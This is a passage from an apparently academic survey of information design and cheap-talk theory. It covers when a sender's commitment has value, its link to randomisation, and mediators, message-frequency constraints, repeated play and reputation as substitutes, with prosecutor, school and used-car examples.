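With a bias above 1/2, neither a mediator nor a blank official report helps, but a truthful report does. Suppose χ is 1/2 and the official report truthfully states whether θ is below 1/2. A strongly biased sender always sends "high" when she interferes. The receiver chooses 1/4 after "low" and 7/12 after "high". Given these choices, the sender prefers "high" in every state if her bias b is at least 5/12, so the example holds for every bias above 1/2. The receiver's loss falls by 1/48, from 1/12 to 1/16, and the sender's loss falls by the same amount.

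## When commitment is worth nothing, and what randomisation has to do with it

If a sender can do as well with cheap talk as with full commitment, she loses nothing when the institution binding her is weak. Kamenica and Lin find that this depends on whether a fully committed sender would need to randomise to get her best payoff. If she would not, commitment is worth nothing to her.

### Signal structures without randomness

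A signal structure is deterministic if it always sends the same message in a given state. Truthful reports and silence are both deterministic. The prosecutor's best investigation is not, because it randomly reports 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty. A committed sender values randomisation if her best payoff is strictly higher than the best she could get with a deterministic signal structure. The prosecutor's best deterministic investigation is the truthful one, which wins 30 convictions out of 100, so randomisation wins her another 30.

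Kamenica and Lin consider finitely many states and actions and any prior that gives every state positive probability. They prove in Theorem 1 that generically, meaning for all payoffs of the two players except a set of measure zero, commitment has value if and only if the committed sender values randomisation.

A prosecutor who was bound to her announcement but could use only deterministic investigations would still win 30 convictions, while an unbound prosecutor wins none. The theorem therefore does not imply that banning randomisation would make commitment worthless.

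### Why a deterministic optimum needs no enforcement

Suppose a deterministic signal structure is optimal for a sender who can commit. Each message tells the receiver only that the state belongs to a certain group. There are finitely many possible groups, and for almost all payoffs the receiver has a single best action for each. That action stays best if his belief changes very slightly, so the sender can alter the signal structure a little without changing what the receiver does.

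Suppose that in some state θ the structure prescribes message m, but the sender would prefer the action that follows another message, m′. She could announce a structure that sends m′ with a small probability ε in state θ and is otherwise the same. The receiver would respond to every message as before, and the sender's expected payoff would rise by ε times the prior probability of θ times the difference between her payoffs from the two actions. This is impossible, because the original structure was optimal.

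In every state, therefore, the prescribed message already leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes best among those that any message induces. She would send it even without commitment, so the signal structure is a cheap-talk equilibrium.

The prosecutor's truthful investigation fails this test. After "guilty" the judge strictly prefers to convict, so he would still convict if she also reported a few innocent defendants as guilty. She can report more of them as guilty until he is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Lin show that, generically, such indifference is equivalent to the other two conditions, so commitment has value if and only if every optimal signal structure leaves the receiver with more than one best action after some message.

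### Why a sender who has to randomise needs commitment

For the other half of the theorem, suppose that some cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender her full-commitment payoff. Kamenica and Lin show in two steps that some deterministic signal structure then also gives her that payoff.

First, the receiver cannot mix between actions. If he mixed between two actions after some message, he would be indifferent between them. The sender would have to be indifferent too, since otherwise she could do better under full commitment by having him always take the one she prefers. With two states, a belief is a single number, and the two players would be indifferent at the same number only by coincidence. With three states, the beliefs that leave each player indifferent form a line, and the two lines may cross. But a sender with full commitment could then replace the message with two others that induce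 beliefs on the receiver's line, one on each side of the crossing. He would be indifferent after both, while she would strictly prefer one action after the first and the other after the second. If he broke ties in her favour, she would get more than her full-commitment payoff, which is a contradiction.

Second, the sender does not need to mix either. For almost all payoffs, no two actions are equally good for her in the same state, so if she sends two different messages in one state, both must lead to the same action. She can merge all the messages that lead to the same action into one, and the receiver will still find that action best because it was best after each message separately. She then sends only one message in each state, so the signal structure is deterministic.

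The same two steps prove Theorem 2, which starts from a sender who cannot commit. Generically, commitment has value if her best cheap-talk equilibrium gives her more than any equilibrium in which she does not randomise. The think tank is an example, because it has to randomise its recommendations to do better than it would by staying silent.

The converse of Theorem 2 is false. A prosecutor who cannot commit wins no convictions whether or not she randomises, so randomisation is worth nothing to her, but commitment would win her 60 convictions.

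### Unfair grades

Kamenica and Lin interpret randomisation through the example of a school that grades its students. Each student applies to a different employer, who sees only that student's grade. A student's attributes are relevant if either the employer or the school cares about them, and irrelevant otherwise. A grading scheme is fair if students with the same relevant attributes always get the same grade.

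Suppose a school has 30 strong students and 70 weak ones, the same numbers as in the prosecutor example. The school wants everyone hired, but an employer hires only applicants who are at least as likely to be strong as weak. The school does best by giving an A to all the strong students and 30 of the weak ones, and a B to the other 40. It can choose the 30 deterministically, using an irrelevant attribute such as surname, but the scheme is then unfair.

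Theorem 1 therefore implies that, generically, a school gains from committing to a grading policy if and only if its ideal scheme is unfair. This also applies to policies that commit the school to less than a complete scheme. The University of Chicago Law School fixes the share of students who receive each narrow range of grades, and the university's business school caps the average grade in a course at B+. No such policy can benefit a school more than full commitment would, so if the school gains from the policy, full commitment has value too, and the school's ideal scheme must be unfair.

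A curve or a cap on its own is weak evidence that a school would like to grade unfairly, because the policy may have other purposes. Kamenica and Lin mention that a school may want to stop professors who inflate grades to avoid complaints, and that a policy can help employers agree on what a grade means. The theorem also doesn't imply that a school with a curve actually grades unfairly, since the curve may prevent the school from using its ideal scheme.

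### Small values and infinite sets

Theorem 1 gives the conditions under which the two values are zero, but when randomisation is worth a little, commitment can be worth much more. In the earlier example, the firm gains 0.01 by investing in a good economy and loses 1 by investing in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The leader gets 1 if the firm invests. A truthful report gives her 0.5 on average. The best report also returns "good" for 1 percent of bad economies and gives her 0.505, so randomisation is worth only 0.005. Commitment is worth 0.505, because without it the firm never invests.

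The reverse can also happen, as in another of Kamenica and Lin's examples. Two states are equally likely, and the receiver has three actions:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sender 0, receiver 1 | Sender 2, receiver 0 | Sender −2, receiver −2 |
| B | Sender 3, receiver −2 | Sender −1, receiver 0 | Sender 1, receiver 1 |

Silence and full disclosure each give the sender 0.5. She can get 1, the most possible under full commitment, by always sending "unclear" in state A and, in state B, sending "unclear" half the time and "B" the other half. After "unclear", the probability of state B is 1/3, and the receiver is indifferent between actions 1 and 2. If he takes each half the time, she is willing to follow this rule without commitment, because both messages give her 1 in state B, while in state A "unclear" gives her 1 and "B" gives her −2. Randomisation therefore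 raises her payoff by 0.5, and commitment would not raise it further.

This example is one of the exceptions to Theorem 1, because the sender is indifferent between actions 1 and 2 at exactly the belief where the receiver is. But a slight change in the payoffs only slightly changes the value of randomisation and the value of commitment. So for a positive share of payoffs, the value of randomisation is large while the value of commitment is very small.

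The sender's value function in the example is continuous because she is indifferent wherever the receiver switches actions. According to Kamenica and Lin, Elliot Lipnowski proved in a 2020 note that commitment has no value whenever the value function is continuous and there are finitely many states and actions. Almost no payoffs meet the continuity condition exactly. The result also depends on finiteness, since the leader whose payoff is the square of the firm's investment has a continuous value function but still gains from commitment.

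Theorem 1 can also fail with infinitely many actions. In the uniform-quadratic example, a bound sender does best by revealing the state exactly, without randomising, yet an unbound sender would exaggerate. The proof does not apply because the receiver adjusts his action to every small change in his belief, so the sender cannot alter the signal structure without altering his action. Kamenica and Lin study a two-state version in which the receiver must choose from evenly spaced actions. If the sender's bias is above 1/2, she gains slightly by randomising just enough to make him round up, and the theorem holds again.

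A bound sender never needs to randomise when there are infinitely many states, each with zero probability, and finitely many actions. She can use fine details of the state in place of a coin, as the school does with surnames, but she may still need commitment.

### How often commitment has no value

Commitment lacks value in more than a few special cases, which makes the theorems more important. Kamenica and Lin's Theorem 3 puts a lower bound on the share of such cases. They draw each player's payoff from each action in each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With |A| actions, commitment has no value in at least 1/|A|^|A| of cases, whatever the prior and however many states there are. As the number of states grows, the share approaches this bound. Their earlier draft proves the same result for draws from any distributions in which no single payoff has positive probability.

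The lower bound comes from cases in which the sender can simply ask for what she wants:

1. Sort the states into groups according to the sender's favourite action in each.
2. Suppose she tells the receiver only which group the state is in. By symmetry, her favourite action for that group is also his best action with probability 1/|A|.
3. The draws for different groups are independent, and there are at most |A| groups, so he is willing to comply in every group with probability at least 1/|A|^|A|.

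If he always complies, she gets her favourite action in every state and has no use for commitment.

With few states, commitment can have no value even if the sender gets much less than she would if the receiver took her favourite action in every state. With many states, such cases are rare, because every action is very likely to be the favourite of both players in at least one state. With two actions and 20 states, for example, the probability is more than 99 percent. An optimal signal structure must then lead to each action with positive probability, since otherwise a bound sender could gain by occasionally revealing a state in which both players want the missing action. If cheap talk reaches the same payoff, an unbound sender can obtain any action by sending the right message, so she must be getting her favourite in every state.

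The share is about a quarter with two actions, but it falls to 1/27 with three and 1/256 with four. So if payoffs are drawn in this way, commitment is worth something in most problems with many states and more than two actions. These figures do not estimate how often commitment matters in practice, because payoffs in applications are not random draws. The two players' interests are usually related, and neighbouring states usually have similar payoffs.

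The sender can get her favourite action even when her interests differ from the receiver's. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7, for example, the judge would convict everyone without any report. The prosecutor would get her ideal outcome without needing commitment, and the judge would learn nothing.

### Senders who care only about the action

Theorems 1 and 2 also hold when the sender's preferences are state-independent. Lipnowski and Ravid had already reached a similar conclusion by fixing the payoffs and varying the prior. They show that with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, either cheap talk gives the sender the highest payoff available at any belief, or the sender strictly gains from commitment.

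Their proof uses the graph of the quasiconcavification, which consists of flat steps. A prior inside any step except the highest lies between another belief on the same step and a belief that gives the sender her highest payoff. A bound sender can induce these two beliefs, which gives her an average payoff above the step. In the think tank's case, if the prior probability that reform 2 is the good one is p, with p between 0 and 3/4, an unbound think tank gets 1 and a bound one gets 1 + 4p/3.

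Kamenica and Lin add that, if no two actions give the sender the same payoff, cheap talk can match full commitment only when giving the receiver no information does too. The sender must get the same payoff from every message, and the receiver does not randomise, so every message must lead to the same action. The receiver would also take that action without any message.

Exact ties between actions are mathematically exceptional but common in practice. A seller may earn the same whichever of her products a customer buys. In Lipnowski and Ravid's model of such a seller, her best strategy without commitment is to name the product that suits the customer most, and he has no reason to doubt her. A think tank that valued both reforms equally could likewise get its highest payoff from honest advice, and would get nothing by staying silent.

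### What a mediator adds

A sender who cannot commit to a messaging rule might use a mediator who can. The mediator turns her private reports into messages but cannot check whether the reports are true. Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, compare this arrangement with cheap talk and full commitment for senders whose preferences do not depend on the state.

Cheap talk, mediation and full commitment differ in how the sender's payoff may vary with the receiver's posterior. The payoff must be constant under cheap talk and can vary freely under full commitment. With a mediator, it can vary, but its covariance with the posterior probability of each state must be zero. If high payoffs tended to come with a high posterior probability of some state, the sender would gain by reporting that state whether or not it was true.

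In Corrao and Dai's example, a seller lists a product that suits one of two kinds of buyer. Suppose the product is a laptop made either for designers or for gamers, and the prior probability that it is made for gamers is 0.2. There are two designers and one gamer, and each buys if the probability that the laptop suits them is at least 1/3. All three buy if the probability that it is made for gamers is from 1/3 to 2/3. Below that range only the two designers buy, and above it only the gamer does.

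Cheap talk cannot bring the seller more than two sales. A platform that acts as mediator can do better with three messages. Out of 150 laptops, 30 are for gamers and 120 for designers:

| Message | Laptops for gamers | Laptops for designers | Sales per laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Designers" | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| "Either" | 20 | 40 | 3 |
| "Gamers" | 10 | 0 | 1 |

A seller who reports a gaming laptop gets three sales with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, an average of 7/3. A seller who reports a designer's laptop gets three sales with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, which also averages 7/3. The seller therefore has no reason to lie. The platform needs the message "gamers", although it reduces sales, because otherwise every seller would claim to have a gaming laptop.

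If the platform could verify the product, it could drop that message. It would send "either" for all 30 gaming laptops and 60 of the others, and average sales would rise to 2.6.

Corrao and Dai prove that mediation gives the sender her full-commitment payoff only if cheap talk does too. If her payoff varies across messages in a mediated outcome, we can change each message's frequency by a percentage proportional to how far its payoff lies above or below the average. Her payoff and the receiver's posterior have zero covariance in the mediated outcome, so the average posterior still equals the prior, and a sender with full commitment could produce the new distribution. The change raises her average payoff by an amount proportional to the variance of the old payoffs, so the mediated outcome gave her less than full commitment would.

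A mediator improves on cheap talk only if the sender's payoff first rises above her best cheap-talk payoff and then falls below it as the receiver's belief moves away from the prior in some direction. This happens for the seller as buyers become surer that the laptop is for gamers. It does not happen for the prosecutor, the leader or the think tank, so a mediator would not help any of them.

In *The value of mediated communication*, Salamanca (2021) uses a version of concavification to characterise the most a mediator can achieve for the sender. He first adjusts her payoffs by shadow prices, which measure how hard it is to keep her reports honest in each state, and then concavifies the adjusted value function.

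### How hard the best payoff is to compute

A linear program gives the best payoff under full commitment. Its objective and constraints are all linear, so computers can solve it efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of state and action. For the prosecutor, let x be the probability that a defendant is guilty and convicted, and y the probability that he is innocent and convicted. She maximises x + y, where x is at most 0.3, y is at most 0.7, and y is at most x so that the judge is willing to convict. The solution is x = y = 0.3, which gives a conviction rate of 60 percent. The incentive constraints for a mediator are linear too.

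Cheap talk is much harder to solve. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove that even approximating the sender's best cheap-talk payoff to within a certain constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for all games unless P equals NP. Deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does is also NP-hard. They conclude that cheap talk probably has no general formula as simple as concavification.

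They trace the difficulty to two features of cheap talk. The sender may use only messages that are optimal for her given the state. She also cannot induce a new belief by switching to an unused message, because the receiver would not know how to interpret it. A linear program can handle either feature alone but not both together.

Theorem 1 avoids part of this problem. One can tell whether commitment has value by solving the linear program and checking whether any solution is a deterministic signal structure, without finding a cheap-talk equilibrium. If it does, measuring that value still requires the best cheap-talk payoff.

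That payoff can be computed efficiently when the sender's preferences are state-independent, when the receiver has only two actions, or when the number of states is fixed, however many actions there are. Babichenko and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists when the number of actions is fixed at three or more and the number of states can grow.

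## Message frequencies, repetition and reputation as substitutes for commitment

A receiver who cannot check individual messages may still be able to count them. Many universities publish their grade distributions, and the distribution of a credit rating agency's scores is also public. The public would notice if a university that had promised a certain share of A's gave everyone an A, but not if it gave the promised number of A's to the wrong students.

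In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a sender bound only by such totals. She announces a signal structure, and the receiver sees how often she sends each message but not the states in which she sends it. She can therefore switch secretly to any other signal structure with the same message frequencies. If she changed the frequencies, the receiver could treat all her messages as uninformative, so she keeps them fixed as long as her payoff from persuasion is at least her payoff from silence. Lin and Liu call the announced signal structure credible if no secret switch would raise her payoff, given how the receiver responds to each message. This sense of "credible" is unrelated to the probability χ.

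### A used-car seller and a school

In Lin and Liu's first example, 30 percent of a seller's cars are good and the rest are bad. The price is fixed. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 from a bad one, so he buys if the car is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one.

If she were fully bound, she would use the prosecutor's rule. Out of 100 cars, 60 would pass, half of them bad, and buyers would buy all 60, for a total payoff of 120.

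Now suppose buyers see only the pass rate. The seller can secretly fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 of the 70 bad ones, which keeps the pass rate at 60 percent. If buyers went on buying every car that passed, she would get 120 from sales and another 30 from the good cars she kept, so buyers who understand this incentive will not trust a pass.

No other announcement would help her. To sell any cars, she needs a message for which at least half the cars are good. Only 30 percent of all the cars are good, so some other message must leave the buyer unwilling to buy, and some of the cars with that message are bad. The seller can swap a good car from the first group for a bad car from the second. This raises her payoff from the two cars from 2 to 3, because she still sells one car for 2 but keeps the good car, worth 1 to her, instead of the bad one, worth 0. She therefore cannot convey any useful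 information, and her payoff is 30, the value of the good cars she keeps.

The second example has the same students and employers as the example with the unfair grades, but the school gets 2 for placing a strong student, 1 for placing a weak one and 0 for a student who is not hired. Its best policy under full commitment is still to give 60 A's, half of them to weak students, for a total payoff of 90.

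The school cannot profit by cheating on this policy. If it keeps the number of A's at 60, the only change that matters is to take an A from a strong student and give it to a weak one, which replaces a placement worth 2 with one worth 1. The school can therefore sustain the full-commitment policy even though employers see only the grade distribution.

### The condition that rules out profitable swaps

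Lin and Liu's Theorem 1 describes every outcome (a joint distribution of states and actions) that a sender bound only by message frequencies can achieve. Such an outcome must satisfy two conditions. The first is obedience, which means that each action must be the receiver's best choice given the message that leads to it.

The second condition, cyclical monotonicity, concerns the sender. Take any list of state-action pairs that occur with positive probability, (θ₁, a₁), (θ₂, a₂), …, (θₙ, aₙ). Now give each state the action of the next pair on the list, and give the last state the first action. This must not raise the sender's total payoff:

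u(θ₁, a₁) + u(θ₂, a₂) + … + u(θₙ, aₙ) ≥ u(θ₁, a₂) + u(θ₂, a₃) + … + u(θₙ, a₁),

where u is the sender's payoff.

For the used-car seller, the pairs (good, buy) and (bad, not buy) give 2 + 0 = 2 on the left and 1 + 2 = 3 on the right, so the condition fails. For the school, the pairs (strong, hire) and (weak, not hire) give 2 + 0 = 2 on the left and 0 + 1 = 1 on the right, so the condition holds.

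Any secret change that preserves the message frequencies reshuffles messages among cases. Every reshuffle can be split into closed loops, in which each case takes the next one's message, so a reshuffle can be profitable only if at least one of its loops is. It is enough to check loops no longer than the number of states or the number of messages, whichever is larger, which takes finitely many steps.

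Checking exchanges between two cases can miss a profitable exchange among three. Suppose a school has placed three students, one in each of three jobs arranged in a circle. It gains 1 for every student who moves one job clockwise and loses 2 for every student who moves one job anticlockwise. If two students trade jobs, one moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise, so the school loses 1 overall. If all three move one job clockwise, it gains 3.

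### Incentives that move together or apart

The two examples differ in how the sender's gain from a transaction varies with quality. The used-car seller gains less from selling a good car than a bad one, while the buyer gains more from buying a good one. The school and the employer both gain more when the student is strong.

For the general result, Lin and Liu rank the states and the actions from low to high. A payoff function is supermodular if moving to a higher action is worth at least as much in a higher state as in a lower one, and submodular if it is worth at most as much. Suppose the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular and the receiver's is submodular. Then no useful communication is credible, because whenever two messages lead to different actions, the sender wants to swap the messages between some of the states in which it sends them. The used-car seller fits this result if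 we rank "not buy" above "buy".

If both payoffs are supermodular and the receiver has only two actions, the sender can get her full-commitment payoff. Any exchange she would want to make secretly then also benefits the receiver, so she can include it in the signal structure she announces.

With more than two actions, aligned incentives do not guarantee this. In another of Lin and Liu's examples, the state is high with probability 0.6 and both payoffs are strictly supermodular. The receiver chooses a "moderate" action if his belief that the state is high is between 0.25 and 0.5, and a "strong" one if it is between 0.5 and 0.75. If his belief is below 0.25 or above 0.75, he takes extreme actions that the sender dislikes. The moderate action gives her 0.75 in either state, while the strong one gives her 1 in the high state and 0.5 in the low state.

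Silence leads to the strong action and gives the sender 0.8 on average. With full commitment, she can get about 0.84 by inducing beliefs of 0.25 and 0.75, but both messages then cover a mixture of high and low states. She could swap the messages between a high state that leads to the moderate action and a low state that leads to the strong one, raising her total payoff from those two cases from 1.25 to 1.75. No credible signal structure gives her more than silence.

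Lin and Liu identify three conditions under which a sender does gain from credible persuasion when both payoffs are supermodular:

- She prefers the highest action in every state, as the school does, and would gain from persuasion under full commitment.
- She wants the highest action in the highest state and the lowest action in the lowest state. A doctor and a patient may agree in this way about very severe and very mild cases while disagreeing about those in between.
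- She prefers full disclosure to silence.

The first two results hold for almost every prior.

### The market for lemons

In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality, so owners of good cars may refuse to sell. Lin and Liu show that honest disclosure is not a credible remedy when buyers can see only message frequencies.

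For example, suppose half the cars are good. A good car is worth 10 to the seller and 12 to buyers, and a bad one is worth 2 to the seller and 4 to buyers. Two buyers compete for each car, which drives the price up to what they expect it to be worth. Without information, buyers expect a car to be worth 8. The seller won't sell a good car for 8, so only bad cars sell, at a price of 4. Her average payoff is 7, from selling the bad cars for 4 and keeping the good ones, which are worth 10 to her. If she could commit to full disclosure, good cars would sell for 12 and bad ones for 4, for an average payoff of 8.

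But if buyers believed her labels, she would switch them. She could sell a bad car labelled "good" for 12 and keep a good car labelled "bad", which is worth 10 to her. The two cars would then bring her 22 instead of 16.

Lin and Liu prove that no credible disclosure gives the seller more than her best payoff from silence. After any message, she sells cars up to some cutoff quality and keeps the better ones. If one message had a higher cutoff than another, she could swap the messages for cars just below the higher cutoff and cars just above the lower one. She would then sell the lower-quality cars at the higher price and keep the higher-quality ones. All messages must therefore have the same cutoff. There is then also an equilibrium without disclosure in which she sells cars up to that cutoff or a higher one, so she does at least as well by staying silent.

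### Why the prosecutor keeps all her convictions

When the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, every signal structure is credible. If the prosecutor has to send exactly 60 reports of "guilty", she gets 60 convictions whichever defendants she names. Swapping reports between defendants can't raise her payoff, so she gets as much as under full commitment. The same is true of any sender whose payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the state and another that depends only on the action.

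Lipnowski and colleagues' prosecutor, by contrast, loses every conviction when χ falls below 4/7. The two models restrict different deviations. With probability 1 − χ, Lipnowski and colleagues' prosecutor can change "innocent" to "guilty", which raises the total number of "guilty" reports. Lin and Liu's prosecutor can tamper with every case, but she has to remove one "guilty" report for each one she adds. She is tempted only to send more "guilty" reports, which the fixed frequencies prevent.

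By contrast, the used-car seller sells no cars with fixed frequencies. If she can instead override the official report with some probability, she passes every car whenever she gets the chance, because selling even a good car is worth more to her than keeping it. She behaves just like the prosecutor, and her threshold is also 4/7. Above it she sells 60 cars out of 100.

| Sender | Most transactions, χ = 0.5 | Most transactions, χ = 0.8 | Most transactions, fixed frequencies |
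|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor (convictions) | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| School (students hired) | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Used-car seller (sales) | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The prosecutor's 60 convictions are less secure than the school's placements, because she would neither gain nor lose by cheating, whereas the school would lose. If a proper investigation took any effort, she could avoid it by accusing 60 defendants at random, and the judge would then be right to acquit them all.

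### Counting messages over a long relationship

An outside rule, such as a grading curve, may fix the message frequencies. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, shows that a long relationship can have the same effect without one. In each period, the sender sees the current state and sends a message, and the receiver acts. The sender never sees the receiver's actions, and the receiver never sees the states but remembers all the messages.

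The receiver divides time into long blocks and sets a quota for each action. The think tank from the beginning gets 2 from reform 2 and 1 from reform 1. In a block of 300 periods, the lawmaker passes reform 2 exactly 200 times and reform 1 exactly 100 times. He follows the think tank's recommendations while the quotas last. If it recommends reform 2 for the 201st time, he passes reform 1 instead. The think tank's average payoff is 5/3 whatever it does, so it is willing to follow its full-commitment rule. With quotas of 150 each, it could do no better than to be honest, which would give it an average of 3/2.

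Jain's main result is that, if the players are patient enough, long-run cheap talk can sustain any equilibrium payoff of the model with fixed frequencies, and any mixture of such payoffs. The state may depend on its previous value, but the chance of moving to a different state must depend only on the new state. If the states are independent over time, no other payoffs can be sustained. Patience therefore does not help the used-car seller if buyers never learn the quality of past cars.

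When states are linked over time, the receiver can also check which messages follow one another. He may then detect some swaps of messages that don't change how often each message is sent, which allows equilibria outside Lin and Liu's model.

The theorem relies on approximate equilibrium, in which players ignore very small gains. Near the end of a block, the lawmaker sometimes has to reject advice that he would do better to follow. These losses are negligible on average, but because nobody sees his actions, a lawmaker who cared about small gains would stop enforcing the quotas. Jain notes that Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Using exact equilibria and a fixed degree of patience, they found that repetition does not benefit a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state.

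### When receivers can see past lies

Receivers often find out afterwards whether a message was true. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies a seller who meets a new customer each period. The product is worth 3 to the customer with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. It sells for 2, and the seller earns 1 from each sale. After buying, the customer leaves a public review. With full commitment, the seller would recommend every good product and half of the bad ones, and sell in 2/3 of the periods.

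A patient seller with a complete public record earns only 1/3 on average, even if reviews are always accurate. To follow the full-commitment rule, she must be willing to say "don't buy" for half of the bad products. She is willing only if a false recommendation costs her as much in future sales as it earns today. Customers can impose this cost by ignoring her for a while after each false recommendation. But this cancels her gain from the false recommendations, so on balance she earns money only from good products, just as she would by always telling the truth.

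Best and Quigley show that, in general, the most she can earn in each state is the lowest payoff from any message she sends in that state. For a prior μ, her best long-run payoff is therefore the largest possible value of

Σ μ(θ) × [lowest payoff among the messages sent in state θ],

where the sum runs over all states. Under cheap talk, her payoff is limited by the lowest payoff among all her messages, whatever the state. The think tank gets 1 from cheap talk, 3/2 with a complete public record and 5/3 with full commitment.

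If her rule is deterministic, this limit does not reduce her payoff. Apart from exceptional cases, a patient sender with a public record gets her full-commitment payoff if and only if her best rule is deterministic and receivers observe past states perfectly.

Inaccurate reviews reduce her payoff further, because customers then punish her for honest recommendations too. If each review is accurate with probability p, her average payoff is at most (2p − 1)/(3p). This limit is about 0.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.22 when p is 0.75.

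The think tank does better when it faces Jain's lawmaker, who never learns the truth, than when there is a complete record of past states. Jain's lawmaker stays for the whole relationship and enforces quotas even when doing so leaves him slightly worse off. Best and Quigley's customers buy once and do what is best for them at that moment.

### Records that leave something out

Best and Quigley suggest two ways to avoid the losses from punishment. In the first, the seller tosses a coin under a cup and looks at it before making her recommendation. The customer sees the coin only after deciding whether to buy, and then records the result with his review. The seller says "don't buy" only if the product is bad and the coin shows tails. Her recommendations are as unpredictable to the customer as before, but everyone can check afterwards whether she followed the rule. If reviews are always accurate,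 punishment is never needed and she earns 2/3. If reviews are sometimes inaccurate, she is still sometimes punished for honest recommendations.

The second remedy also works with inaccurate reviews. A platform rates the seller "good" or "bad" and hides everything else. A good rating lasts for a long run of reviews, and the seller keeps it if the number of bad reviews in that run stays below a limit. Otherwise she gets a bad rating for a fixed time, during which customers ignore her. Over a long run, chance errors in the reviews nearly cancel out, so a seller who lies at about the permitted rate almost always passes. Her payoff comes arbitrarily close to what she would get with full commitment.

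The secrecy is essential because at some points in a run the seller has so few bad reviews that she can safely recommend every product, and a customer who knew this would ignore her. He knows neither the past reviews nor the date of the next test, so he can respond only to her average behaviour, and on average her recommendations are worth following. According to the published version of *Persuasion for the long run*, coarse summaries of this kind can support any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk. This moves the need for commitment from the sender to the platform, which has to apply its test as announced and keep the details hidden.

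Best and Quigley connect their model to a 2002 rule from the National Association of Securities Dealers, a US self-regulatory body, that required brokerages to disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. Afterwards, the share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent, and prices began to respond more strongly to them. One would expect this if disclosing the distribution makes recommendations more believable, although a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from that of other market changes at the time.

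### A sender who may be following a rule

Receivers may also suspect that the sender always follows a fixed rule. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) adds this possibility to a repeated version of the prosecutor's problem, with a new receiver in each period who can see all past states and messages. With some probability, the sender is a "behavioural type", who always reports a favourable state truthfully and misreports an unfavourable one at a fixed rate. Otherwise she is rational and can imitate that type. Her reputation is the probability receivers attach to her being the behavioural type.

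Suppose the type reports 40 percent of innocent defendants as guilty, a little below the full-commitment rate of 3/7. A prosecutor known to follow that rule would convict 30 guilty and 28 innocent defendants out of 100. Mathevet and colleagues use a general theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine to show that, with any initial reputation above zero, a sufficiently patient rational prosecutor gets at least about 58 convictions per 100 defendants in every equilibrium. As the type's rate approaches 3/7, this minimum approaches 60. The results of Best and Quigley and of Jain are weaker in this respect, because they show only that some equilibrium gives the sender her full-commitment payoff.

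Reputation avoids the waste of Best and Quigley's punishments, in which the judge ignores the prosecutor for long periods. When she admits that a defendant is innocent, she loses a conviction but gains reputation, and when she lies, she loses reputation. These changes in reputation can keep her indifferent between admitting innocence and lying. When her reputation is very high, she lies about every innocent defendant and the judge still believes her.

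This result requires the sender to be patient enough for the type she imitates. For any fixed degree of patience, if the type's rate is too close to 3/7, she does no better than she would without a reputation, getting at most 30 convictions, unless her reputation is already extremely high. Such a type leaves the judge almost indifferent, so the judge would stop convicting if the rational prosecutor lied noticeably more often than the type. But if she lies about as often as the type does, honesty hardly improves her reputation, so it brings her no reward.

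Mathevet and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a rational sender eventually loses her reputation as receivers learn her type. If she is patient, this happens so late that it has little effect on her average payoff.

If receivers see past messages but never past states, they can learn how often the sender reports "guilty" but not in which states she does so. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that a patient sender can still secure her commitment payoff if the rule she would commit to is strictly better for her than any other rule with the same message frequencies. This condition is a strict form of cyclical monotonicity on states and the sender's own actions. Receivers must also be able to rule out other behavioural types with the same message frequencies, or at least consider them much less likely.

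Pure cheap talk with state-independent preferences fails the strict test because the prosecutor is indifferent among all rules that report 60 percent of defendants as guilty. A judge who sees that percentage therefore need not infer that the defendants reported as guilty include those who are. Luo and Wolitzky find that a small cost of lying can remove this indifference, and their result then covers every deterministic rule and some random ones.

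### A sender who may dislike lying

Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, assumes that all senders are rational, so there are no behavioural types. Everyone knows that a sender would rather lie about an unfavourable state if the receiver would believe her. But lying has a psychological cost, and only she knows its size. Pei measures this cost, c, as a fraction of her gain from the action she wants, so c is between 0 and 1. Receivers see all past states and recommendations.

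If everyone knew the sender's cost, her average payoff could not exceed p, the probability of a favourable state. As in Best and Quigley's model, this is because she must be willing to tell the truth about an unfavourable state whenever receivers trust her. For the prosecutor, p is 0.3.

When the cost is private, receivers may trust a sender who is certain to lie, because they think she might be a more scrupulous one who would not. A sender with a low cost can therefore profit by imitating one with a higher cost. Let c₁ be the highest cost that receivers consider possible. Pei proves that the best equilibrium payoff of a very patient sender with cost c is

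p + (c₁ − c) × p / [2p + c₁(1 − 2p)].

The sender with cost c₁ is the most scrupulous, so she has nobody more trustworthy to imitate and gets only p. In the best equilibrium, she would also get exactly p if she copied a sender with a lower cost. The fraction in the formula is the share of periods in which the lower-cost sender lies, and each lie costs that sender c₁ − c less than it would cost the most scrupulous sender.

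For p = 0.3, a sender who does not mind lying at all can do as follows:

| Highest cost receivers consider possible | Share of periods in which they trust her | Her best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 0.58 |
| Close to 1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0.60 |

As c₁ approaches 1, every sender's best payoff approaches what she would get with full commitment. The probability of the most scrupulous sender does not matter as long as it is positive, because a patient sender can take a long time to build her reputation.

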